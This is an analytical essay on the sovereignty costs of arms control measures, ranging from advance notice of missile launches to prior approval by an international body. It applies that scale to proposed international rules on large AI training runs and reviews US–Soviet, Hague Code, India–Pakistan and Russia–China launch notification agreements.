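# Sovereignty costs in arms control, from advance notice to prior approval, and where AI measures fall

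## What a sovereignty cost is and which measures impose one

A promise to give notice of missile tests and a promise to ask permission for them both bind a state and take something from it, but only the promise to ask permission gives someone else the decision. A government that has promised a day's notice can launch the day after it sends the message, whereas one that has promised to ask permission may not be allowed to launch at all.

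The sovereignty cost of an international measure is the freedom to decide, or the control over territory and secrets, that a government gives up by accepting it. Rival states have often agreed to tell each other about missile launches, exchange data on their forces and let foreign aircraft fly overhead, but they have rarely let an outside body decide whether they may go ahead with an activity. Governments now face similar choices over artificial intelligence, where proposals range from shared alerts about accidents to an international licence for training the largest models.

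### The term and a dispute about its breadth

In *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, Hathaway (2008) traced what seems to be the earliest use of the term "sovereignty costs" to a discussion of the Marshall Plan in a 1994 article by Robert Pahre. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal defined the term broadly in a 2000 article on hard and soft international law. In their account, sovereignty costs rise from "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", through the loss of authority over decisions in a whole area of policy, to deeper encroachments on the state.

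Hathaway thinks the low end of that range is too low. Any treaty that works changes some outcome, so a literal reading would count every effective treaty as a loss of sovereignty. Hathaway prefers to count only reductions in a state's autonomy, and concludes that an agreement that grants no authority to an international institution probably imposes little or no sovereignty cost.

For arms control, it seems too narrow to count only authority given to an international institution as a sovereignty cost. When American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in the late 1980s, no international institution had authority over either government, yet each had let officers of its main enemy onto some of its most secret ground. A definition that fits such cases would count lost control over territory or secrets as a cost, with or without an international body, but would not count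 a changed outcome by itself.

### Why a binding treaty can cost little

It would be natural to expect the cost to rise with legal force. That is only partly true, and the framework that Abbott and Snidal use helps to explain why. It has three dimensions, which Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, set out at length:

- Obligation: how far a rule legally binds the state.
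- Precision: how clearly the rule defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
- Delegation: how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, use the same scheme. Pure hard law is high on all three dimensions, and soft law begins once an agreement is weaker on any of them. Shaffer and Pollack list lower sovereignty costs in sensitive areas among the advantages that defenders of soft law claim for it.

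Abbott and colleagues rate the US–Soviet arms control treaties high on obligation and precision but low on delegation. The 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is also binding and quite precise, and it too delegates almost no legal authority. No court or agency rules on what the text means, so each government interprets it for itself and argues with the others through diplomats.

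Most arms control agreements also let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. This clause is repeated from the 1963 treaty. Abbott and colleagues note that the drafters nonetheless meant it as a restraint, because without it states might have claimed an unconditional right to leave.

A precise treaty without delegation still imposes a sovereignty cost. Abbott and colleagues deliberately leave the strictness of the rules out of their measure, but strict rules can be a burden. The 1963 treaty, for example, barred every state that joined from atmospheric nuclear testing. However, a government knows the sovereignty cost of such a treaty on the day it signs, because nobody can add to the text later without its consent.

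### Why a body with power to decide can cost much

A grant of authority removes that assurance. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley 2008) uses "delegation" for cases in which at least two states give an international body the power to decide something or to act. It distinguishes delegation from a commitment, in which a state only promises to behave in a certain way. The body may be a court, a secretariat or a meeting of the member states themselves. For instance, the conference that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so a member can vote against a decision and still be subject to it.

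Bradley and Kelley expect the largest shifts in decision-making where a body can make binding rules that individual states need not ratify, or where its judgments take direct effect in domestic law. They expect the sovereignty cost to grow with the body's independence, because governments find an independent body harder to control. They also expect the cost to be especially high in security matters, because these concern the preservation of the state.

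Delegation also changes the effect of precision. Vague wording leaves a state free to read a rule as it likes, unless an international body has authority over the rule's meaning, in which case the vagueness gives that body more power. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the United States, which pressed for clear and specific definitions of each offence at the 1998 Rome conference on the International Criminal Court because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation.

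Hathaway doubts that states lose much even when they delegate authority. They consent to delegations and can usually revoke them, so a delegation is often better understood as a use of sovereign authority than as a reduction of it. This argument is persuasive about legal status but weaker about cost, and Hathaway concedes that the officials who ratify a treaty may not be the ones who ordinarily make the law, that preferences change, that a body may stretch its mandate, and that a weak state may consent under pressure.

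Leaving a treaty can also be harder than its text suggests. Bradley and Kelley contrast a stand-alone protocol on consular disputes, which the United States left in 2005, with the European Court of Human Rights, which is so closely tied to membership of the Council of Europe that a state could hardly leave the court without also leaving the Council. Withdrawal is slow too, so a right to leave after several months' notice is not much help to a state that has been refused permission for a test next week.

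### Secrecy, territory and the final decision

Governments can lose quite different things under the one heading of sovereignty cost, and it is worth keeping them apart.

A state loses secrecy when it tells others something it would otherwise have hidden, such as a launch date, the position of a missile or the number of its warheads. This loss is hard to undo, because rivals keep what they have learned even after the state leaves a treaty and regains its freedom of action.

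A state gives up some control of its territory when it allows foreigners to enter a base or fly over it. Bradley and Kelley note that monitoring can reduce a state's autonomy, especially if it is physically intrusive, and they list territory among the subjects where delegation has the highest sovereignty costs. An inspection usually reduces secrecy as well, because inspectors may notice things they did not come to check. A government may object to their presence even when it has little to hide.

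The final decision is the power to settle whether an act goes ahead. That power depends heavily on who holds a veto, which allows one member or a blocking group to prevent a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has a veto, so none of them need fear a binding resolution against itself. Bradley and Kelley still count these five as having delegated something, because they have given the Council a role in approving certain uses of force. In any system of permissions, a veto lets a state block what others want, but it doesn't let the state secure an approval it needs, because a rival with a veto on the same body can withhold that approval.

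A measure can take away one of these without affecting the others. For example, inspectors may have access to every room of a factory but no power to close it, while a licensing board could refuse an application without visiting the site.

### A scale from notice to approval

Five kinds of measure come up repeatedly in arms control and in proposals for AI. The table orders them by how close each brings outsiders to the final decision.

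| Measure | What the state must do | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Tell others before it acts. They gain no right to stop the act. | The United States and Russia tell each other about launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least a day ahead. |
| Data exchange | Hand over declared facts at regular intervals, such as the number and location of its weapons. | Until June 2023 the United States gave Russia data on the status and location of its missiles. |
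| Inspection | Let outsiders check what it has declared, on site or from the air. | International inspectors visit chemical plants that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared. |
| Notice and wait | Give notice, hold off for a fixed period, then proceed if it still wishes to. | A state may leave the 1967 Outer Space Treaty one year after giving notice. |
| Prior approval | Refrain from the act until another state or an international body permits it. | Except in self-defence, a state needs the Security Council's authorization to use force on another state's territory without that state's consent. |

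Advance notice and data exchange both consist of sending information to a rival, but governments treat them differently. When Washington announced that it would stop sending the missile data from June 1, 2023, it and Moscow both said they would keep giving notice of launches, China Daily reported. They still do so under their 1988 agreement, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026). Advance notice, which has the lower sovereignty cost, outlasted data exchange, and this fits the order of the table. But it is weak evidence, because Washington was retaliating for Russia's suspension of the treaty that required the data.

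A day's advance notice is in a sense a day's wait, but it need not delay a missile test, because the government has fixed the date long before and can send its message while the crew prepares. Under "notice and wait", the delay is itself the burden. It lasts long enough for others to object, bargain or take precautions, and the state may not shorten it. Between "notice and wait" and prior approval is deemed approval, under which the state may proceed unless the deciding body objects by a deadline.

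The order is a first approximation, to be checked against measures that states have accepted, refused or abandoned. Not every kind of loss increases along the scale. Intrusion on territory is greatest at inspection, in the middle, and a secretive government might well prefer a month's delay to a week of foreign inspectors. The same measure can also impose very different sovereignty costs on two states. Bradley and Kelley compare Iran with the Dominican Republic. Both could in theory accept identical restrictions from the International Atomic Energy Agency on developing nuclear weapons, but the Dominican Republic would give up almost nothing because it has neither the means nor the wish to build them.

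### Training runs, compute and FLOP

Applying the scale to AI takes a few technical terms. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. During the run, computers process huge quantities of text, images or other material and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Compute is computing power. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, are the individual additions and multiplications by which engineers count the size of a run. A common rule of thumb for language models is

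training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would thus need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a little below the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

Governments debate rules for large training runs because a very capable model could help people attack computer networks or make weapons, or could act in ways its developer cannot control, and the damage might cross borders. Governments can base these rules on compute because developers can estimate a run's FLOP in advance, more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and the largest runs need thousands of specialized chips in data centres that few organizations can afford. A training-run declaration would report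 such a run to another government or an international body. Under international licensing, an international body would have to approve the run or the finished model before it could go ahead. Compute is a crude guide to danger because better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and developers can add considerable ability after the main run has ended.

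## How to judge what a measure costs a state

The five kinds of measure in the table above are only labels, and the terms behind a label can vary a great deal. One "notification" might give a single rival the date of a missile test, while another might go to ninety governments a month ahead with a drawing of the warhead. Anyone who has to judge a measure, or draft one, should ask seven questions about its terms, in this order:

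1. What does the state disclose?
2. Does it disclose this before or after the act?
3. Who receives the information?
4. Who can stop the act, and by what vote?
5. What does silence mean?
6. How long must the state wait?
7. How can the state leave?

### Reading the answers

The sovereignty cost of disclosure depends on what a state reveals and when. Revealing a missile's design is a much larger concession than revealing a launch date. A report after the act lets outsiders check what the state did, while a report beforehand also lets them prepare, protest or send a ship to watch. Early disclosure therefore tends to have a higher sovereignty cost, but it is also what rivals most want, because notice after a launch comes too late to reassure them.

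A state may have to give information to one rival, every member of a treaty, an international secretariat or the public. More recipients usually mean more risk, but a secretariat that keeps the information confidential may be safer than a single hostile government.

Whether outsiders can stop an act depends on whether they may forbid it or only object to it. If they may forbid it, the voting rule determines how many of them must agree to do so.

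In any system of permissions, how silence is counted determines what happens when the members are split, busy or slow. In the World Trade Organization (WTO), a proposal passes by consensus if no member present formally objects, so silence counts as a yes. Hathaway describes "tacit" treaty amendments, which a state can prevent only by objecting. In the Security Council, by contrast, a state that wants authorization to use force needs a resolution, so if the Council never votes, the state has no authorization.

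A waiting period burdens a state to the extent that the project loses value during the delay. Thirty days hardly matter to a satellite programme that takes six years, but they could defeat the purpose of a military move in a crisis. The burden also depends on whether the waiting period can restart. If every request for further information begins the thirty days again, a body with no formal power to refuse a project can hold it up indefinitely.

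Hathaway reports the legal scholar Laurence Helfer's classification of exit clauses. Some let a state leave at any time, others only after a fixed number of years or at set intervals, and a few only on a single occasion. The United Nations Charter has no exit clause, and most lawyers regard membership as irrevocable. Where a treaty has no such clause, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from leaving on its own, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

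### Monitoring, regulating and giving permission

Bradley and Kelley identify eight types of authority that states delegate to international bodies: making law, settling disputes, issuing regulations, monitoring and enforcing promises, setting agendas, doing research and giving advice, carrying out policies, and passing authority on to another body. For arms control, the difference between monitoring and regulating matters most.

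A monitoring body checks whether states are keeping promises they have already made. It may only collect and circulate reports, or it may also have the power to conduct compulsory inspections and formally find that a state has broken the rules. A regulatory body makes new rules that fill gaps in the promises or settle what they mean. For instance, WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation of the organization's agreements by a three-fourths vote.

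In May 2006 the committee that monitors the Convention against Torture called on the United States to close its detention camp at Guantánamo Bay. The call drew a lot of attention, but the committee had no power to close the camp, and it stayed open. By contrast, the parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the new limits bind even the parties that voted against them.

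Permission belongs to neither type. Bradley and Kelley class the power to authorize an otherwise forbidden act as legislative, giving the Security Council's power to approve the use of force as an example. Although a permit covers one act and a law covers many, both change what a state may lawfully do, and a monitor cannot do that.

One body often holds several types of authority, so it makes sense to classify each power separately. An agency might receive reports on large projects, decide how large a project must be before a state has to report it, and issue permits for the very largest. A government that thinks of it only as a reporting agency would overlook the powers that constrain it most. Bradley and Kelley group monitoring with enforcement, though they accept that the two differ in nature. It is better to separate them when judging sovereignty costs, because an inspector's finding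 mainly damages a state's reputation, whereas sanctions may force the state to stop what it is doing.

Even pure monitoring has a drawback for states that is unrelated to secrets. In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman (2003) contrasts these agreements with private contracts. A firm that breaks a contract pays damages to the other side, whereas a state that breaks an international agreement mostly loses reputation, which nobody else gains. Monitoring makes compliance more likely, but it also increases the parties' joint loss if a breach occurs. Guzman thinks this is why states so often leave out monitoring and binding dispute settlement, even though both would make their promises more believable.

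Using a large dataset from the United Nations Treaty Series, Koremenos found that almost half of all international agreements involve delegation of some kind. But states most often delegate the resolution of disputes, and a tribunal usually rules on something a state has already done. States give up much less authority this way than they would by letting another body decide whether they may act in the first place.

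### Why asking permission costs more than informing

A government that must ask permission can expect a yes most of the time. It might therefore estimate the cost by multiplying what its projects are worth, on average, by the share of them that the deciding body is likely to refuse. This can be badly wrong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that a state plans ten projects:

| Projects | Value of each | Chance of refusal | Expected loss on each |
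|---|---|---|---|
| Nine routine projects | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| One major project | 550 | 50% | 275 |

The average value is 100 and the average chance of refusal is 6.8%, so the simple estimate is a loss of 6.8 per project. The true expected loss is 9 on the routine projects plus 275 on the major one. That makes 284 in all, or 28.4 per project, about four times the estimate. In general,

average loss = average value × average refusal rate + covariance of value and refusal rate.

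The covariance measures how far refusals fall on the more valuable projects. Here it is 21.6, and it accounts for most of the loss.

Rivalry gives good reason to expect a large covariance. States rarely spend diplomatic effort on blocking a rival's routine tests. They most want to stop projects that would give the rival a real advantage, and these are often the ones the rival values most. The deciding body's approval rate will then understate the cost. In the example, it approves 93.2% of applications and still destroys 28.4% of the total value.

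The record can be even more misleading if governments drop projects they expect the body to refuse. Suppose the state drops its major project without applying. The body now approves 98% of the applications it receives, but the state loses 55.9 per project.

If the state only had to give advance notice of the same ten projects, none would be refused. The state would lose only the value its rivals could take away by acting on the warning. If that were 1% of each project's value, the loss would average 1.

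Counting the full value of a refused project exaggerates the loss, which is only the difference between that project and the next best thing the state could do. As with Iran and the Dominican Republic, the cost depends on what the state would otherwise have done. If the state in the example could replace its major project with an unregulated one worth 500, it would lose only 50 from a refusal, and the average loss would fall to 3.4. A state therefore loses little from prior approval when it has good substitutes, but a great deal when it has staked its plans on one project.

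### When being watched costs more than being limited

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) gives a strong reason to doubt that disclosure is as light a burden as it has seemed so far. Arming is costly, and rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing on the balance of power that an arms race would produce. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of cheating. But a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect, so if it refuses, something must make inspection dangerous.

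They warn that inspectors may learn more than the inspection requires. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

In their model one state is tempted to arm in secret and another state watches it. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unprofitable, which they call the transparency requirement. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is

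[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces new weapons in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. G is how much better off a cheating state would be with the weapons than if it were punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit.

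To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let S be 10, G be 60 and k be 1. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success, the monitor must be able to detect it at least 44% of the time. If the chance is 15%, the requirement rises to 76%.

A deal must also be safe for the state that opens itself up. The more the monitor learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and past some point it would rather exploit its knowledge than keep the deal. Suppose this point comes when monitoring detects 60% of secret efforts. At a 10% chance of success a deal is possible, because any level between 44% and 60% is both good enough and safe enough. At 15% there is no such level, and the two states fail to agree even though a deal would leave both better off. With inspectors on site, S and G shift somewhat, because the monitor can use what it has learned when it punishes a cheat. Coe and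 Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

Their historical cases fit this fairly well. Between the world wars, Britain accepted binding limits on its large warships, which took years to build in open yards where spies could count them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could switch to military use quickly, and Britain resisted inspection. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

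An outsider who judges the cost of a measure only by what it is meant to reveal can make a serious mistake. Iraq under Saddam Hussein is the starkest case. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to presidential palaces and to sites of the Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Office concealed the weapons programmes and also ran Saddam's personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents plan a coup, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

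In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that inspectors should be able to visit any Soviet missile facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, much as it had rejected President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies plan for mutual overflights. American policymakers eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American stealth technology and radar. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. By then, the Soviet leadership had decided that its generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. Officials can evidently exaggerate the military value of a secret, so a negotiator should find out whom the secrecy protects.

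Coe and Vaynman selected these cases themselves, and they had much less access to internal Soviet debates than to American ones. The problem is still substantial, because the arms races involved account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

The burden an inspection places on a state depends on what else is near the thing inspectors need to see. Plants that make fissile material, the explosive core of a nuclear weapon, are large, few and slow. A ban on making the material is therefore easier to check than a ban on building it into bombs, which a state could do quickly at any of its military bases. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.

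In principle, a neutral inspector could remove the conflict by reporting only whether the state had complied. But both sides would have to trust that the inspector was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated the team, and the experience of Iraq is discouraging. Technical devices may do better. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that checks on large-scale AI development could similarly expose models, data and code to theft. They favour methods that would confirm a declaration without revealing the confidential information behind it, though many still need to be built or tested.

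### Exposure and control

Measures ranging from advance notice to prior approval differ in at least two ways, exposure and control. Exposure is how much outsiders learn that they could use against the state. Control is how far outsiders can prevent the state from acting.

| | Outsiders cannot stop the act | Outsiders can stop the act |
|---|---|---|
| Little exposure | A day's notice of a missile test | A permit that a body grants on the basis of a few declared figures |
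| Much exposure | Inspections at any time and place | A permit that depends on such inspections |

Day-ahead notice has a lower sovereignty cost than a permit with inspections for any state, because the state reveals less and doesn't need approval. Whether unlimited inspections have a higher sovereignty cost than a permit based on a few figures depends on the state.

An open society may worry more about control than exposure because it has already published much of what an inspector would find, while a closed society may worry more about exposure. Coe and Vaynman found this difference in the Cold War, when the United States tended to favour inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. A single score combining exposure and control would hide this difference, so it is better to rate a measure on each and then ask which the government in question fears more.

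Money matters less. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* lists the material cost of satellites, equipment and frequent inspections alongside the cost of revealing weaknesses, but the budget for inspectors is usually trivial compared with the cost of an arms race.

### Do consent and gain cancel the cost?

Hathaway would regard much of this accounting as one-sided, because critics of delegation count what a state gives up but overlook that it consented and expected to gain. A state may accept limits to get others to accept the same limits, to coordinate, or to bind its own successors.

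Prior approval is a hard test for the argument from consent, because a state consents to the procedure before it knows what will be refused. Hathaway answers that governments know a body with discretion will sometimes decide against them, and usually want it to have that discretion. That is a fair reply, but the government that is refused may not be the one that consented. By Hathaway's count, the 187 states with constitutions in the mid-2000s had adopted entirely new ones 261 times since 1960. The body may also expand its own powers. The European Court of Justice ruled that European law prevails over national law and that individuals can rely on it in national courts, although the founding treaty provided for neither. A licensing body could similarly extend the list of acts that need its permission.

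The right to leave gives Hathaway stronger support, as the earlier example shows. Suppose the state could respond to a refusal by leaving the treaty at once, but would lose 200 through damaged reputation and lost cooperation. It would accept the refusal of a routine project worth 50. If the body refused the major project, the state would leave and lose 200 instead of 550. Its expected loss per project would fall from 28.4 to 10.9.

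That greatly reduces the sovereignty cost, unless the project would be worthless by the time withdrawal takes effect. But easy exit also lets the rival leave. A state that can escape every important refusal by withdrawing has not really accepted prior approval, so its partners will trust its promise less.

The argument from gain needs a second calculation, because a rival would have to ask permission too. Suppose both states have the same ten projects and the same chances of refusal, with no way out. Suppose also that the rival's routine projects are harmless but its major project would harm the state. The state loses 284 on its own projects and has an even chance of avoiding the harm through a refusal, so it comes out ahead only if the harm exceeds 568, slightly more than its own major project is worth to it. An activity that could start an epidemic or an accidental war might well pass this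 test. Ordinary military advantage probably would not, because each side's gain is the other's loss and the two roughly cancel. The calculation also assumes that the body treats both states alike. If it refused the rival's major project only a quarter of the time, the harm would have to exceed 1,136.

Rivals have particular reason to doubt that a common body would treat them evenly. In the formal model of *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, states delegate to an international organization only if their preferences are similar enough and they are fairly sure what the others want. Delegation gives each state a stronger incentive to misrepresent its wishes to shift the common policy in its favor, which can wipe out the gains from coordination.

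Monitoring seems to need almost the opposite conditions. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes others less sure of its intentions. A state that is certain its enemy will cheat won't sign an agreement, but one that has begun to doubt this may take the risk if it can inspect closely. If both arguments are right, the uncertainty that leads enemies to let inspectors in would also make them unwilling to hand over the decision.

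## Advance notice of missile launches and military exercises

A state that gives advance notice does not have to admit inspectors or give up any decision. The best-tested example is a six-article agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on May 31, 1988. Each side agreed to notify the other before launching a long-range ballistic missile, and the agreement has outlasted every treaty that capped the two countries' nuclear arsenals.

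### The 1988 agreement, clause by clause

Washington and Moscow had already accepted narrower duties. From 1971 each had to announce launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction, and from 1972 each had to warn pilots and sailors away from danger areas on the high seas. Those warnings did not have to mention a missile, and some launches fell under neither rule, according to a short history in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. President Reagan proposed notice of all long-range launches in 1982, and negotiators wrote it into the draft of START, a much larger treaty on strategic arms. By May 1988 the two sides' wording was so similar that Washington suggested making this part a separate agreement, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1988). They signed it within weeks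 and signed START in 1991.

Article I sets out the main duty, which is to give the other government at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area for any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The governments send this notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of offices in Washington and Moscow that they agreed to set up in 1987.

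Article II keeps this duty from interfering with the test. A notice is valid for four days from the announced date, so a government doesn't have to send another if bad weather delays the launch within that period. It also doesn't have to report a cancellation.

Article III sets how precise the report must be. For a submarine launch, the government names only a body of water or one quadrant of an ocean, which reveals almost nothing about the submarine's position. It must give coordinates for the impact area but may make that area as large as it likes. It doesn't have to disclose the type of missile, the number of warheads or the purpose of the test.

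Under the last three articles, the two sides consult if both want to, their other agreements are unaffected, and either may withdraw after 12 months' written notice. The agreement has no expiry date.

The agreement gives the recipient of a notice no right to object, ask for a delay, send an observer or demand an explanation. It also has no inspection clause, but neither side needs one, because satellites and radar detect a long-range missile within minutes, and a government that skipped a notice would soon face a complaint from the other.

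### What the notifying state gains

A state has a reason to tell its main enemy about its missile tests, even if it gets only the same notice in return, because it would suffer if the enemy mistook one for an attack. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and less from a submarine near the coast, so a leader who learns of an unexplained launch has only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

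Suppose, using invented numbers, that each unannounced test has a one in 100,000 chance of provoking a mistaken strike. A state that runs 20 tests a year would face a risk of about 0.6% over 30 years. If notice removed nine-tenths of that risk, the state could cut it to 0.06% by sending a few hundred short messages, even if its rival never sent any in return.

In TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko describes how advance notice helps early-warning crews. A crew that expects a test can assess it beforehand and then only has to track it. The crew can also check the missile's path against the areas announced in the notice, which makes it hard to disguise an attack as a test.

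However, the notice has to reach the radar crews. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch about a month earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

Russia has given notice even where the 1988 agreement did not require it. In November 2024 it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro and warned the United States first, as Pacific Forum notes. The Kremlin said that Russia sent the warning 30 minutes before the launch, and that it had no duty to do so because the missile had an intermediate range. Although Russia was attacking a country that the United States was arming, it had good reason to make sure the United States did not mistake the missile for one aimed at NATO.

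Advance notice still has a sovereignty cost, because a rival that knows the date and area of a launch can have ships, aircraft and satellites in place to record the flight. Pacific Forum suggests this may be one reason China has avoided a launch agreement with the United States. China also has less to gain from one, because it does not normally test its missiles toward the east, and American tests do not threaten its territory.

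### Three later agreements

Other governments have adopted advance notice on different terms. The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct is open to all UN members. India and Pakistan signed their own agreement in 2005, and Russia and China signed one in 2009. Pacific Forum summarizes the main terms of all three.

| | US–Soviet, 1988 | Hague Code, 2002 | India–Pakistan, 2005 | Russia–China, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
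| Legal force | Binding | Political commitment | Binding | Binding, subject to ratification |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours | None fixed | 72 hours before a five-day launch window | 24 hours |
| Coverage | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Space rockets, and ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km fired in listed directions |
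| Main gaps | Shorter-range missiles | Cruise missiles | Cruise missiles, and missiles from submerged submarines | Other directions, and a few launches that each side may leave out |

The Hague Code is the loosest of the four. Its members should report a missile's general class, launch window, launch area and planned direction as early as possible. However, the Code sets no deadline and does not firmly define the missiles it covers, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). A government therefore gives up almost no sovereignty by joining, and its neighbours can rely on the Code only to a limited extent.

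The India–Pakistan agreement also limits where missiles may be tested. Launch sites and flight paths must be at least 40 kilometres from the border and the Line of Control in Kashmir, and missiles must land at least 75 kilometres from both. These rules restrict what each state may do on its own territory, which notice alone does not. But the two governments fixed the distances in advance, and neither can refuse the other a particular test.

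Russia wanted a notification agreement with China because most Chinese tests of intercontinental missiles fly north or north-east, toward Russian territory. Under the agreement, China reports only its launches to the west, north-west, north and north-east, and Russia reports only its launches to the east, north-east, south and south-east. Each country thus discloses roughly the launches that might alarm the other. Limiting notice by direction made more sense in 2009 than it does now, because in 2021 China tested a system that could reach Russia even if launched in the opposite direction. The agreement runs until December 2030.

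Each side could also withhold notice of one covered launch during the first five years and may withhold notice of two a year after that. Such an exemption reduces what a government reveals by more than the number of launches suggests, because the government will use it for the tests it most wants to hide, and its partner loses the information it would most like to have.

From 2001 South Korea had to tell its ally, the United States, about every missile test, under guidelines that also limited the range of South Korean missiles. The two governments lifted the restrictions in 2021, and it is not publicly known whether South Korea still gives notice.

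The United States and Russia tried to go much further in 2000. They agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow, staffed by 16 Americans and 19 Russians, where each side would share what its early-warning systems detected. A companion agreement extended notice to shorter-range missiles and space launches, and required a report within 48 hours after each launch. The centre never opened. Pacific Forum concludes that modest agreements between two states tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail. That may well be right, but this case is weak evidence for it, because disputes over American missile defences, funding, liability and tax held up the centre, and apparently not concerns about secrets.

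### How well states comply

No one outside the participating governments can calculate what share of launches they announce. Members of the Hague Code keep their notices confidential, as do Russia and China, so the public record consists of complaints and official assurances.

By that standard the 1988 agreement has done best, with no reported disruptions. Compliance with the Hague Code has been patchy. The United States sent no notices at first because it was waiting for the arrangements of 2000 to take effect. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that others were not doing the same. The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reported that in 2010 Washington promised notice of "the majority" of its long-range missile launches, which left it free to launch some without notice. Russia's behaviour shows that governments treat notice as a concession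 to trade, even though it also protects the sender.

India and Pakistan each complain that the other has failed to announce some launches. Pacific Forum bases this on interviews with senior officials in both capitals between 2022 and 2025, and gives no count.

### US–Russian notices after New START

In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty's inspections and data exchange broke down, but both countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under a separate agreement. The Russian foreign ministry confirmed in October 2023 that it was still sending these notices. In April 2025 the State Department described the agreement as in force independently of New START.

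New START expired on February 5, 2026. Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) reported that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's main limits informally. Russia continued testing, and fired intercontinental missiles from Plesetsk, in its north-west, to a range on the Kamchatka Peninsula in May and again in August, according to Meduza's *Russia test-fires ICBM toward Kamchatka* (2026). These flights began and ended in Russia, so they fall under the 1988 agreement but not the 1971 rule.

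The notices have apparently continued. On August 22, 2026, the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia was sending them to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). This is only one party's account, but the United States has not publicly contradicted it. That is some evidence for the claim, since each country can detect the other's launches and both have been quick to allege breaches of other agreements.

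The decision to sign a separate launch notice agreement in 1988 proved important because START, which also required launch notice, expired in December 2009. If the duty had existed only in the large treaties, the parties would have had to act to preserve it then and again in 2026.

### Longer notice for warships and exercises

A day's notice is enough for a missile test because the danger is a few minutes of confusion over whether the launch is an attack. Rivals who fear a naval race or an invasion want weeks or months of notice.

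Naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had capped the total tonnage of warships that Britain, the United States and Japan could own. Japan refused to renew the caps and walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France then signed a treaty that set no limit on how many ships each could build. It kept limits on the size of ships and guns and otherwise relied on notice. Each government had to send the others its building programme every year and report each ship's displacement, dimensions, speed and armament at least four months before laying the keel.

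This was a case of notice and wait, and the wait was a light burden. A battleship took several years to build, and its owner could spend the four months finishing drawings and ordering steel. The wait mattered more to the other governments, which could adjust their own programmes before construction began.

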